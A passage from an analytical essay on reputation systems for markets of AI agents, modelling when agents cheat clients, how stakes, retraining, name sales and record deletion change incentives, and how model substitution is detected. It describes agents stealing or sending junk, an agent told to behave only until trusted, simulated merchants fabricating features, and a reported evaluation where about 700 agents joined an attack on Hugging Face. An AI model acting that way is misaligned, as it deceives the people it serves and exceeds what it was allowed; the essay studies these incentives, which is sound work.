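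### The agent's choice

Suppose the data-cleaning agent takes payment in advance and rents computing time with its clients' money. In each period, clients entrust it with a volume of business v. The agent keeps a fraction f of v as its fee if it does the work, or a larger fraction θ if it steals the money. The main example sets f at 6% and θ at 70%. These values are illustrative, not estimates from a real market.

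The volume, v, depends on the agent's score, F, and on the depth of the record behind it, M. Both F and M lie between 0 and 1. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so a score of 0.9 gives a volume of 0.3 if the depth is 0.1, but 0.9 if the depth is also 0.9.

After an honest period, the score moves a fraction λ of the way towards the latest rating. If λ is 0.1, for example, one perfect rating raises a score of 0.8 to 0.82. The depth moves towards the level of recent activity in the same way, by a fraction ρ. The agent also chooses the quality of its work, q. Higher quality improves its rating, but work of quality q costs it c(q).

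An agent that cheats pays κ, the direct part of the reset cost (such as setting up a new identity), and restarts with a low score and little depth. It also loses future business, in an amount that depends on how low it restarts.

A Bellman equation describes a choice that comes up again every period. If V(F, M) is the most the agent can expect to earn in total from its present position, then

V(F, M) = max { θv − κ + βV(restart), fv + max over q of [βV(next) − c(q)] }.

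Cheating brings in θv now, costs κ and leaves the agent with the discounted value of a restart. Honest work brings in fv, minus the cost of the quality the agent chooses, and leaves it with the discounted value of its next position. The agent chooses the option with the larger total. Gatta and colleagues prove that V never falls when the score or the depth rises, so a better reputation is worth at least as much to the agent as a worse one. But the most profitable way to use that reputation may be to cheat clients.

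### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

The equation has a simple solution when reputations change very slowly. In the limiting case, λ and ρ are both 0, and an honest agent's record never changes. If honesty is worthwhile today, it is worthwhile in every later period too, and the agent earns fv/(1−β) in total. (Quality has no effect on the score in this case, so the agent supplies as little as possible. "Honest" here means only that it doesn't steal.)

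Temptation is the value of cheating minus the value of honest work:

temptation = [θ − f/(1−β)]v − κ + βV(restart).

Only the part in square brackets multiplies v. It compares what the agent can steal from one unit of business with all the fees that unit would bring in over time. If θ is larger than f/(1−β), temptation rises with reputation. With θ at 0.7 and f at 0.06, this happens when β is below about 0.914. Above that value, a better reputation makes the agent less inclined to cheat.

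Whether the agent cheats also depends on κ and on the value of a restart. Suppose a restarted agent attracts a volume of 0.01.

| Discount factor β | κ = 0.05 | κ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Cheats when v is above about 0.45 | Always cheats |
| 0.95 | Never cheats | Cheats when v is below about 0.23 |

When κ is 0.05, a restarted agent has no reason to cheat again, because it would steal only 0.007 and pay 0.05. It stays honest instead and earns a fee of 0.0006 per period, worth 0.006 in total if β is 0.9. An established agent therefore gets 0.7v − 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.006 by cheating and 0.6v by staying honest, so cheating is more profitable when v exceeds 0.446. If β is 0.95, honesty is worth 1.2v and is more profitable at any volume.

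When κ is only 0.001, a restarted agent can keep stealing and starting again, gaining 0.006 each time, which is ten times the honest fee. With β at 0.95, these gains are worth 0.12 in total. An established agent then gets 0.7v − 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.12 by cheating and 1.2v by staying honest, so it cheats if v is below 0.226.

Different agents cheat in the two kinds of market. In the market where β is 0.9 and κ is 0.05, clients can safely use a newcomer, but the agents with the best records cheat. In the market where β is 0.95 and κ is 0.001, the small agents cheat and the best ones are safe to use. A small increase in the reset cost is enough to fix the second market, where any κ above 0.0064 removes the gain from cheating for newcomers and every agent with more business. In the first market, deterring an agent with a volume of 1 takes a κ of about 0.105. A fixed entry fee that is high enough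 to deter newcomers can therefore be far too low to deter the agents that clients trust most.

Gatta and colleagues relate β to how often clients arrive. An agent that gets a job every hour has a β closer to 1 than one that gets a job every month. The effective β is also lower if the owner might leave the market. A 5% chance of leaving in each period lowers a β of 0.95 to about 0.90. With κ at 0.05, an agent that would never have cheated at 0.95 now cheats once its volume exceeds about 0.53.

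### Faster-changing reputations

In the limiting case, an agent that restarts with a volume of 0.01 stays at that volume permanently. A real agent could rebuild its reputation, which would make restarting more valuable. Gatta and colleagues prove that their conclusions still hold when λ and ρ are slightly above 0, except for agents close to the point where cheating becomes worthwhile. For faster rates, they solve the full equation numerically on a grid with 300 values each for score, depth and quality.

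When λ and ρ were 0.001, the boundary between honesty and cheating almost matched the formula. The match worsened as the rates rose to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, and in parts of the grid temptation no longer rose steadily with reputation. The formula therefore works well for an agent with thousands of past ratings, where one more hardly changes the score, but poorly when a few recent ratings decide it.

They also measured the share of all combinations of score and depth at which cheating pays. This share fell as β rose, as the formula would suggest. It gives every combination equal weight, so it doesn't predict how many agents will cheat. In the limiting case with β at 0.9 and κ at 0.05, for example, cheating pays in about 48% of combinations. But if reputations grew slowly from a low start, agents would tend to cheat soon after their volume passed 0.45, and few would reach the better combinations.

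### Why a forced restart can deter cheating

Gatta and colleagues find that an agent has less reason to cheat if misconduct forces it to restart under a new identity than if it can keep its old one. This seems to contradict the earlier sections, in which a new identity lets an agent escape punishment.

This happens because an agent that cheats and keeps its old name loses little in their model. If an agent with a score and depth of 0.9 each steals from its clients and gets the worst possible rating, and λ and ρ are both 0.1, its score falls to 0.81, its depth hardly changes, and its volume falls from 0.90 to about 0.86. It keeps 95% of its business, whereas a forced restart would cut its volume to 0.01.

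In Friedman and Resnick's market, an offender does better under a new name, because it earns nothing under its old one, while a newcomer only has to accept poor treatment at first.

After cheating, an agent that can either keep its damaged name or start a fresh one can expect the larger of V(damaged name) and V(fresh name) − κ. The option to restart never lowers this value, and it weakens deterrence only if V(fresh name) − κ is the larger of the two. This also limits what a platform can achieve by punishing the old name. Once V(damaged name) falls below V(fresh name) − κ, further punishment has no effect because the agent will abandon the name.

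The formal proof compares the two punishments while holding the value of every future position fixed. In a complete market, that value would change with the punishment, so the proof does not settle the comparison there. The numerical solutions let this value change, and a forced restart generally still left fewer combinations in which cheating was profitable. But this result depends partly on the assumption that clients give an agent 95% as much business just after it has stolen their money, which few people would do.

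### Stakes that grow with the business

A stake is a bond of the kind described in the previous section. In this model, the agent locks up a share s of its volume v, so a large laboratory would post more than a hobbyist. An agent that cheats forfeits its stake, which is called slashing, so cheating brings in only (θ − s)v − κ.

If locking up the money costs an honest agent a per period for each unit, its earnings fall from fv to (f − as)v.

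A small stake can be enough to prevent cheating when reputation already provides most of the deterrence. For example, the agent with β at 0.9 and κ at 0.05 cheats once v exceeds 0.446. If a is 0.03, a stake of 8% would raise that threshold to 1.02, which is more volume than any agent can attract. Without the threat of losing future business, the stake would have to be about 61% to make theft unprofitable within a single period.

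#### How a larger stake can raise temptation

A cheat loses its stake once, but an honest agent bears the cost of locking up its stake in every period. Over time, this cost adds up to a/(1−β) per unit of stake. If a is larger than 1−β, keeping the stake locked up costs an honest agent more than losing it costs a cheat.

For example, let β be 0.975, a be 0.05 and κ be 0.001. The table shows temptation in the limiting case. The agent cheats if the number is positive.

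| Stake | Temptation at v = 0.1 | Temptation at v = 1 | Agent cheats when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | −1.467 | v is below about 0.14 |
| 30% of volume | −0.024 | −1.284 | v is below about 0.08 |

The stake raises temptation for the agent with a volume of 1, but that agent still has far more to gain from honesty. The agent with a volume of 0.1 was close to the boundary, and the stake stops it from cheating. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as a is less than f, even where it raises temptation. In their full numerical solutions, larger stakes also generally reduced the share of combinations in which cheating was more profitable than honesty.

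In practice, a is probably not often much larger than 1−β. An agent that can earn 5% per period elsewhere should also discount its future earnings by about 5% per period, and any chance that it will leave the market lowers β further.

#### When slashing is uncertain

The proof also assumes that a cheat always loses its stake, which is a strong assumption when work is hard to judge. Suppose clients notice a theft and desert the agent, but the authority can prove only a quarter of cases. The expected penalty is then a quarter of the stake, while an honest agent still has to lock up the whole stake. A larger stake raises the temptation to cheat at high volumes if a is more than a quarter of 1−β, which is a much easier condition to meet.

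Requiring a stake can lead an honest agent to cheat, the opposite of what the platform intended. Suppose the earlier agent, with β at 0.9, κ at 0.05 and a at 0.03, has a volume of 0.42. Without a stake, honesty is worth 0.252 and cheating 0.249, so the agent stays honest. With a stake of 30% and a one-in-four chance of losing it, honesty is worth 0.214 and cheating 0.217, so the agent cheats. The volume above which the agent cheats falls from about 0.45 to 0.39. The platform would do better to improve detection than to ask for a larger stake.

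*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, divides the penalty into the probability of detection, the size of the stake and the share confiscated, and shows that deterrence rises with each. It considers separately whether the cost of locking up capital would keep honest agents from taking part. Running a language model on a task typically costs between $0.10 and $1, and *AgentCity* estimates that the return an agent gives up on its stake can be about a hundred times as much. A $10,000 stake locked up for a week, for instance, costs an owner about $19 if the capital would otherwise earn 10% a year. Only institutions, pools of investors and owners with idle money could then afford to take on high-risk work, unless the pay for each job covered the cost of the stake.

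Gatta and colleagues show that, among agents that never cheat, a larger stake never raises the quality of work they choose to provide and may lower it. Better work brings in more business later, but a larger stake locks up more capital for each unit of that business, so each unit earns less. They conclude that a platform should set the stake no higher than it needs to prevent theft. Paying interest on the stake or accepting assets that have few other uses would reduce the problem.

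### If clients see the betrayal coming

The model's main weakness is that it assumes how clients respond to a record. Volume is a fixed function of score and depth, even where the model implies that the agent is about to cheat its clients. In the example with β at 0.9 and κ at 0.05, anyone who knew the figures could work out that an agent with a volume above 0.446 will cheat, but the model's clients still send it money.

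Economists usually treat reputation differently. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) explains that when sellers differ only in what they choose to do, a seller's reputation is what buyers believe the seller will do in equilibrium. A client who judged agents this way would care less about an agent's average rating than about whether the agent still has a reason to be honest.

Clients who can decide how much to entrust to an agent could protect themselves by never giving any agent a volume above 0.446, which would leave the agent in the example with no reason to cheat. The best agents would then get less business than their records seem to justify, and the market would lose the trade above the cap. In the example with β at 0.95 and κ at 0.001, clients would have to be cautious with newcomers instead. A newcomer gains nothing by stealing if its volume is at most κ/(θ − f), which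 is about 0.0016 here. Starting newcomers at that level instead of 0.01 would also remove the established agents' reason to cheat, because a restart would be worth so little. This is the same remedy as dues and low starting scores.

A cap on volume does not help if a job is all or nothing. If clients knew that an agent would cheat once it reached a certain score, they would refuse to deal with it from that point, so the agent would cheat earlier, as with a known last day of trade. The same reasoning rules out any predictable date, so any cheating that remains has to be hard to predict. In the model in *Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2001), governments betray the public erratically and regain its trust only gradually.

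Clients' beliefs can also reverse what the model predicts about honest effort. Under the assumed demand function, an agent that never cheats works at least as hard after its score falls, because a better rating adds more business when the score is low. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, a study of eBay, instead uses a model in which buyers learn what kind of seller they face. In that model, a seller's first negative rating lowers its effort as well as its reputation, so its sales and prices fall and further negative ratings arrive faster. Sellers with worse records are also more likely to leave, possibly to return under a new identity.

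#### Clients who know that records can be edited

Reputation does not necessarily work better when clients understand the agent's incentives. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a firm that meets a new customer each period. Some firms are honest, so they always supply high quality and never alter their records. The others are opportunistic and can erase any period's entry for less than high quality would have cost them. A firm might do this by offering an unhappy customer a small refund to withdraw a review. Customers know all this, but they see only the entries that remain.

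An opportunistic firm still has a reason to build a good record, because customers trust firms with longer records more, and a firm with a long enough record is worth more than one that could bind itself to high quality forever. But Pei proves that if firms last long enough, an opportunistic firm's average lifetime payoff is close to what it would earn if nobody ever trusted it, even if only a small fraction of firms are opportunistic.

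An opportunistic firm will supply high quality only if doing so keeps improving its prospects, as with the agents that could delete entries in Pei's other model. But customers know that honest firms have never erased anything and so tend to have long records, which makes a short record suspicious. The longer firms typically last, the longer an honest firm's record is, and the more slowly a new firm can earn trust. If firms typically last long enough, trust grows too slowly to give an opportunistic firm enough reason to supply high quality in every period.

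Honest firms cannot solve this by agreeing to show less of their history. Pei considers any rule for how much of its record an honest firm reveals, such as showing half its entries. If firms last long enough, no such rule lets an opportunistic firm earn more than it would if customers saw no records. Hiding the records helps only if honest firms are so common that customers would trust a firm they knew nothing about.

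Pei's result does not carry over directly to renaming, because renaming also erases good entries, but it undermines the use of a fixed demand function. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, an agent with a longer future is always easier to deter, and a newcomer's volume stays at 0.01 however long other agents last. In Pei's model, customers are more suspicious of a short record when agents live longer, so the same newcomer would attract less business in a market of long-lived agents than in one where most agents are young.

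## What a record still says after retraining, sale or deletion

Clients use an agent's record to predict how it will treat them, which gives whoever profits from the agent a reason to keep the record clean. As long as the agent stays the same, using the record for prediction also deters misconduct. After a developer retrains the agent, the old record may be a poor guide to its behaviour, but if clients ignore it for that reason, the developer loses nothing from the earlier misconduct.

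### Believing in a repair

Suppose the data-cleaning agent has sent junk in 20% of its dealings. Its developer retrains it and claims it now does so in only 2%. Clients think the claim is as likely to be true as false, so they expect junk 11% of the time.

The agent then delivers careful work ten times in a row. The chance of this is about 82% (0.98¹⁰) if the repair worked and about 11% (0.8¹⁰) if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability clients assign to the repair having worked rises to 0.82/(0.82 + 0.11), or about 88%.

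| Careful deliveries in a row | Belief that the repair worked | Expected rate of junk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
| 5 | 73% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 88% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 98% | 2.3% |

An unrepaired agent is ten times as likely as a repaired one to deliver junk. One junk delivery right after the ten careful ones would lower clients' belief that the repair worked from 88% to 43%. Their starting belief also matters. If the developer had already announced several repairs that failed, clients might start at 10%, and ten careful deliveries would bring them only to 46%.

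Clients can still use the old record here to predict what will happen if the repair failed, but they shouldn't add the old dealings to the new ones as if the same agent had been responsible for both.

### Claiming a repair to get a clean record

The calculation assumes that an unrepaired agent can't avoid sending junk, but a developer could tell the agent to behave well until clients trust it again. Suppose half of all unrepaired agents are given this instruction and make no mistakes while following it. Ten careful deliveries would then raise belief in the repair from 50% to only 60%. Ten more would lower it to 57%, because a repaired agent still makes occasional mistakes and an unrepaired agent following the instruction makes none.

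Even if every repair were genuine, forgiving too easily would remove the deterrent against cheating. If clients clear an agent's record whenever its developer announces a new version, the developer can let the agent cheat, announce a repair and start again, as if it could rename the agent at will.

A client that cares only about its next job has no reason to prevent this. If it believes the repair worked, it would lose a good trade by refusing the agent. By contrast, veterans gain when they collect dues from newcomers. The market therefore needs a rule that attaches a penalty to forgiveness.

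For example, it could clear an offender's record only after the developer spends an amount R on retraining and an independent tester confirms the retraining. In Friedman and Resnick's market, with a tenth of the agents leaving each period, R must be at least 1.11 to deter cheating. This equals the entry fee worked out earlier and deters cheating for the same reason, but honest newcomers don't have to pay it.

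The cost deters cheating, and the test checks whether a repair has made the agent safer. A developer that had to give 1.11 to charity instead would be just as reluctant to cheat, but its agent would be no safer afterwards. A cheap repair that passed the test would make the agent safer without discouraging the next offence.

Raising R above the cost of a new name achieves nothing, because the developer would take the new name instead. One round of retraining can also clear the records of every agent that runs on the same model. If 1,000 agents each cheat once, they gain 1,000 in total, so retraining would have to cost about 1,110 to deter a developer that collects all the gains.

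Sometimes misconduct results from a fault in the agent rather than from anyone's choice. The prospect of a lasting bad record can't deter the agent in such cases, but it still gives the developer a reason to look for faults before release.

### A good record with a different model behind it

An agent can also keep a good record after the model that earned it has been replaced. The record may still deter misconduct, because the name's owner has something to lose if the new model behaves badly, but it no longer predicts what clients will get.

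Such changes seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour and asked for one token in reply. They then compared the average log probabilities over 24 requests with those over the next 24. These values fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so they counted only large and unusual shifts.

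In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Checking an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for the two methods it was tested against.

Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, only about 42% of endpoints would go a year without one. But some of the 37 may have been hardware or software changes with little effect on behaviour, which the method can't distinguish from a new model. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

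In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model from its output alone, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. They use prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With random sampling turned off, a model normally starts its reply to a prompt the same way every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two tokens. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so it starts using the same one consistently.

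Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. An agent that rented the old model would have kept its name and record while a different model made its decisions. Together AI had announced the switch, but the agent's clients would have had no particular reason to read the changelog.

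A provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to detect because no single response reveals it. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it. A legitimate change of settings shifts all the responses together, while a substitute model produces individual responses that stay unusual under any setting. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. On endpoints with no substitution, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time.

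These are good results, but one alarm isn't enough to conclude that a provider is substituting responses. If 5% of providers substitute a tenth of their responses, and the test has a detection rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, only about one in three alarms would be correct. An alarm is therefore a reason to test again before discounting a record.

A deployer can run such tests on the model it rents, but a client of the translation agent has less access because it sees only the translations. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses trusted execution environments, which are secure areas of a processor that could prove which model had run. Such proof would be stronger evidence than the tests, but providers would have to adopt the hardware.

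### Buying and selling a good name

Selling a name has a similar effect, except that the old owner is paid for the reputation it built. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) summarises a model by Tadelis (1999) in which firms differ in ability and customers know only the history of a firm's name, not whether it has been sold. Firms trade names in every equilibrium, and at least some buyers are less able than the sellers. Good names can't go only to good firms, because customers would then pay firms with good names so much that weaker firms would want one too.

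Marvel and Ye add new entrants and an unlimited number of periods. Each agent works for two periods and then retires. Its chance of success is fixed and drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Customers pay in advance and value a success at 1. Agents can drop their names at no cost, so those that fail start again under new ones.

When names are not sold, customers pay 2/3 for an agent that succeeded last time, because that is the average chance of success among such agents. They pay 4/9 for an agent with a new name, which may be a genuine newcomer or an agent that failed. An early success therefore earns an agent an extra 2/9 in its second period.

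Suppose retiring agents can sell good names, which go at random to agents that don't have one. Half of all good names then belong to buyers, whose average chance of success is only 4/9. Customers can't tell whether an agent built or bought its name, so they pay 5/9 to any agent with a good one. The premium for success falls to 1/9, which is also the most anyone will pay for a name.

An agent that succeeds twice still gets 2/9 in total, but it receives half of that only when it sells its name at retirement. With a discount factor of 0.9, this delay reduces the expected reward for ability by 5%. Marvel and Ye find that allowing sales reduces entry for this reason. A ban on sales therefore raises entry, which helps when entry is expensive and too few agents would join, but can do harm when entry is cheap and too many would.

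The agents in this model can't choose how hard to work. Marvel and Ye acknowledge that if agents could, the prospect of selling their names might encourage effort, as with the departing owners mentioned earlier. A market in names could then improve deterrence while making each name a worse predictor.

Marvel and Ye point out that US law allows a trademark to be sold only with the right to produce the goods it identifies, while the international TRIPS agreement allows it to be sold alone. A registry for AI agents could adopt either rule. If it required the model, prompt and tools to be transferred with the record, someone would have to check that they were. ERC-8004 lets an owner transfer the name alone.

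### Deleting the bad entries

An agent that keeps its name and model may still be able to delete the entries that count against it. Pei's model of erasable records, outlined earlier, shows why the length of the remaining record then matters so much. Each customer decides how much to buy before seeing the quality of the seller's work. The table gives the seller's payoffs first, and they are the same as the translation agent's.

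| | Customer buys a lot | Customer buys a little |
|---|---|---|
| Seller does good work | 1, 1 | −1, 0.5 |
| Seller does bad work | 2, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

With these payoffs, customers buy a lot if they think the chance of good work is at least 50%. As before, honest sellers always do good work and never delete anything, while opportunistic ones can delete their latest entry, here for 0.5. Customers don't know how long a seller has been in business.

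A seller that customers fully trusted could earn 1.5 per period by doing bad work and deleting the entry every time, while an honest seller earns 1. This potential reward is large enough that a patient opportunistic seller will keep building its record for a long time, but it may still gain very little overall.

Suppose sellers stay for 1,000 periods on average, nine in ten are honest, and the discount factor is 0.9, mostly because sellers are impatient rather than because they might leave. Opportunistic sellers delete every bad entry. Good work costs such a seller 0.5 more than doing bad work and deleting the entry, so each good entry must raise the value of the seller's future by at least 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Since that value can never exceed 15, the seller will add at most 26 good entries.

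Honest sellers soon pass 26 entries, so only about 3% of them would have a record that short or shorter at any time, compared with all the opportunistic sellers. A customer who saw such a short record would put the chance that the seller was honest at about 19%, even though 90% of all sellers are honest.

This suspicion slows the growth of trust. Pei's conditions imply that a seller would need at least 90 good entries to be fully trusted, far more than the 26 that an opportunistic seller is willing to add. In equilibrium, some opportunistic sellers must therefore do bad work at the start and leave the bad entry in place, which makes the remaining short records more trustworthy. But nobody trusts a seller with a visible bad entry again, so an opportunistic seller will leave one in place only if a clean start is worth almost nothing. Its total expected payoff is then at most about 0.56, compared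 with 10 for a seller that everyone trusted to do good work.

Honest sellers with the same payoffs do no better, although they never delete anything. If every customer counts equally, customers' total payoff is surprisingly close to what it would be if they could tell the two kinds of seller apart. The loss falls mostly on sellers and on the early customers who buy little from honest sellers.

The result depends on why sellers discount the future. If they were perfectly patient and discounted only because they might leave, an opportunistic seller could do well in some equilibria, provided honest sellers were common enough. Pei also assumes that honest sellers never make mistakes, so a single bad entry exposes an opportunist. In a market where every agent sometimes errs, a bad entry would be weaker evidence of opportunism.

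It also matters that customers don't know a seller's age. If a platform published the number of dealings each seller had completed, customers could distinguish a seller with 1,000 dealings and only 20 entries from a newcomer with 20 entries. In Pei's basic model, this count would reveal every deletion. Real clients often leave no review, so a gap between dealings and entries would only suggest deletion, but an unusually large gap would still be informative.

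Deletion is even more damaging when both sides can cheat. As noted earlier, *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* finds that deletion can make cooperation impossible. That result also applies when an agent gains exactly as much by cheating as it loses by being cheated, as in the translation agent's market, and it holds however patient or long-lived the agents are.

### Carrying a record from one version to the next

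Releasing a new version can have the same effect as deleting many entries at once if the platform starts a new record for that version. The platform could instead carry the old record over in full, give it less weight, or show both records and let clients judge.

The table compares these rules in two cases. In the first, a bad agent that sent junk in 20 of 100 dealings gets a repair that brings its true junk rate down to 2%, and it then delivers careful work ten times in a row. In the second, a good agent that sent junk in 2 of 100 dealings gets a harmful update that brings its true rate up to 20%, and it sends junk in two of its next ten dealings. The last row assumes that clients know these are the two possible rates and start by treating them as equally likely.

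| Rule | Estimated rate of junk after the repair | Estimated rate of junk after the harmful update |
|---|---|---|
| Carry over every dealing | 18% | 3.6% |
| Count each old dealing as a tenth of a new one | 10% | 11% |
| Count only the new version's dealings | 0% | 20% |
| Show both histories and let clients weigh them | 4% | 19% |

Carrying the whole record over gives the worst predictions. It also gives the developer of a bad agent little reason to repair it, because clients would take a long time to notice the repair, and starting again under a new name might be easier. But it prevents a developer from escaping a record by releasing a new version.

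Giving old dealings less weight is a compromise, but a developer can exploit it if every release reduces the weight again. After two releases, an old dealing would count for only a hundredth of a new one. The platform could avoid this by reducing the weight only as new dealings accumulate, or only after a tester confirms that the agent has changed substantially.

Counting only the new version's dealings comes closest to the true rates in these two cases, but ten dealings are too few to rely on. An agent whose repair had failed would have an 11% chance of making ten careful deliveries in a row, and its estimated rate of junk under this rule would then be 0%. The rule also lets a developer escape a bad record by releasing a new version.

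Showing both histories does nearly as well here and gives clients an estimate before their first dealing with the new version, although real clients would know less about the possible rates than those in the table. It also shows how many earlier versions there were, so a developer on its fifth version in a year couldn't pass it off as a newcomer's work. That kind of confusion is what makes deletion so effective in Pei's model. But each client may forgive a repaired agent because doing so is in that client's own interest, and the developer then loses very little from the earlier misconduct.

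A platform could also keep bad entries but stop counting good ones after each update until the agent passes new tests. This would protect clients from inherited reputations. But an owner with an excellent record would lose part of it by installing a security fix, so the owner might delay the fix or hide the update. The rule would work only if someone could reliably detect undisclosed changes.

The most promising arrangement is probably to show clients both histories, so they can predict how the agent will behave, and to set the penalty separately, so that releasing a new version doesn't shorten it. Suppose the data-cleaning agent cheats on Monday and its developer releases a repaired version that night. Under the localized punishment strategy, the new version would still have to do careful work on Tuesday and accept junk in return. From Wednesday, clients could use the two histories to decide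 how much work to give it.

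## How developers' incentives decide whether agents protect a reputation

Penalizing Tuesday's version of the data-cleaning agent for cheating by Monday's version deters misconduct only if the loss falls on someone who could have prevented it. The agent is often the wrong party to punish, because its developer or deployer sets its objective through training and instructions, and so decides whether it gives any weight to how others will treat it later.

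### Agents that do not look ahead

Reinforcement learning usually takes place in episodes, each a separate attempt at a task, and an agent learns to increase the reward it collects within an episode. Suppose the developer trains the data-cleaning agent in episodes of one trade with a careful partner. Junk earns 2 and careful work earns 1, so the agent learns to send junk. Clients may punish it the next day, but that loss doesn't affect training because it falls outside the episode.

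Longer episodes solve only part of the problem. In an episode of ten trades under the localized punishment strategy, an agent that cheats in any of the first nine gains 1 and loses 2 in the next trade. An agent that cheats in the tenth loses nothing, because the episode ends before it can be punished. The developer could fix this by subtracting the future loss that a bad record causes from the reward at the end of each episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 2 the next day counts as 1.8 today, which is more than the gain of 1. But the developer has to estimate that loss and want the agent to avoid it.

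Gatta and colleagues calculate the temptation to steal within a single period, and warn that it does not determine the best long-run policy because it ignores the value of keeping a reputation. But it does determine the policy of an agent trained to maximise its payoff in a single period. In the earlier example, with β at 0.95 and κ at 0.05, an agent that looks ahead never steals, while one that compares only current payoffs steals whenever 0.7v − 0.05 exceeds 0.06v, which happens when its volume v is above about 0.08.

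A language-model agent can also learn about later consequences from its prompt and memory, but the deployer controls both. In the simulated market of Yang and colleagues, merchants stopped inventing product features after a reminder about their reputation, but those without lasting memory started again once their scores recovered. With lasting memory, the fabrication rate settled at about 20% for Llama-3.3-70B and 16% for Gemma-3-27B. A deployer that wipes an agent's memory between jobs may therefore weaken reputation's deterrent effect, even if it only wants to protect clients' data.

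Training can also favour misconduct by rewarding what is easy to measure. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which models agents that must balance a task against a rule of conduct, cites Holmström and Milgrom's (1991) result that strong incentives for one measurable activity can divert effort from others. A developer can easily check whether the data-cleaning agent returned a file, but it is harder to check whether the agent's methods will lose a client next month.

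The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes testing agents directly for properties such as how much they discount the future and whether they assume that reputation will matter. It expects fine-tuning for helpful and harmless behaviour to be the main influence on current models' tendencies. If so, good conduct by these models would be weak evidence of how agents that developers train for other purposes would behave.

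### Obedient agents can still cheat each other

An agent that does what its principal wants may still harm everyone else. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) treats principals and agents as separate players with their own payoffs. It distinguishes failures of control, where an agent does not act as its principal would like, from failures of cooperation, where agents work badly together even though each serves its own principal.

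Suppose the owners of the translation and data-cleaning agents care only about their payoffs from one trade, and the agents share these preferences perfectly. Both agents send junk, so each owner gets 0 instead of 1. Sourbut and colleagues measure such a loss against the range between the average payoff if every owner got its best outcome and the average if every owner got its worst. Here the range is −1 to 2, so the owners lose a third of it. In other games, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole range, even if owners have perfect control over their agents and there is only one equilibrium.

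Better control therefore cannot replace a reputation that affects the owners. The researchers give principals no actions of their own in the model and leave that extension to future work. But in a market for AI agents, principals and developers can choose an agent's policy and replace the agent, and a bad record has to influence these choices.

### The developer's choice

Suppose a developer runs its own agents. In each period, it decides whether they will work carefully or cheat, and whether to replace them afterwards. Let G be its total gain from misconduct, including anything it saves on testing, and p the chance that clients connect the misconduct to the developer's name. If they do, the developer loses L in the next period. Misconduct pays if

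G > βpL.

The cost of a new name sets an upper limit on L, as it does for an agent. For example, let G be 10, p be 0.8 and β be 0.9. If keeping the name would lose the developer business worth 40 but a new name costs 5, the expected loss is 3.6, which is less than G, so the developer cheats. If a new name costs 40 or more, the expected loss is 28.8, which is more than G, so the developer doesn't cheat.

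The developer also decides when an agent leaves the market, so it can have the agent cheat just before retiring it. A record that follows the developer can deter this, because clients can punish the agent's successor.

When the developer and deployer are different companies, they may gain and lose very different amounts from an agent's cheating. Suppose the deployer makes 10 by having its agent cheat and pays the developer 0.1 per job. If clients blame only the deployer, they can move to another company that rents the same model, and the developer keeps its income. The developer then has little reason to spend even 1 on training the model to refuse dishonest instructions.

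### Records for agents, deployers and developers

A record could attach to an individual agent, a deployer or a developer. Suppose ten deployers each run 100 agents, all built by the same developer, and each agent can gain 2 by cheating. A new name costs an agent 1.2, a deployer 150 and the developer 50,000. The table assumes that clients always detect cheating and that whoever pays for the new name also collects the gains from cheating.

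| Whose record it is | Gain if all the agents it covers cheat | Cost of a new name | Does cheating pay? | Who else suffers if one agent cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2 | 1.2 | Yes | Nobody |
| Deployer | 200 | 150 | Yes, if more than 75 agents cheat | The deployer's other 99 agents |
| Developer | 2,000 | 50,000 | No | The other 999 agents and nine deployers |

Penalties deter most when they fall on the developer, but they also do the most harm to parties that did nothing wrong. A developer's record is less informative about a particular agent, because it mixes the effects of the model with those of ten deployers' prompts and tools. So clients still need the narrower records to choose between agents, even if a broader record determines the penalty.

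In some cases, the public can hold only the developer responsible. *Alignment by Socialization* describes an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents each received a cybersecurity task and an isolated computing environment. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, rather than any individual agent, faced the political consequences. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the company, according to "OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach" (Axios, September 2026).

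### Linking agents does not by itself deter a developer

A developer who can make 1,000 agents cheat at once is no easier to deter than a developer with one agent, even if clients link the agents' records and punish all 1,000 when any one cheats. Suppose each agent gains g by cheating and loses future business worth L. If all n of a developer's agents cheat, the developer gains ng and loses nL. The n cancels, so linking the records deters coordinated cheating only if L is at least g, the same condition as for a single agent.

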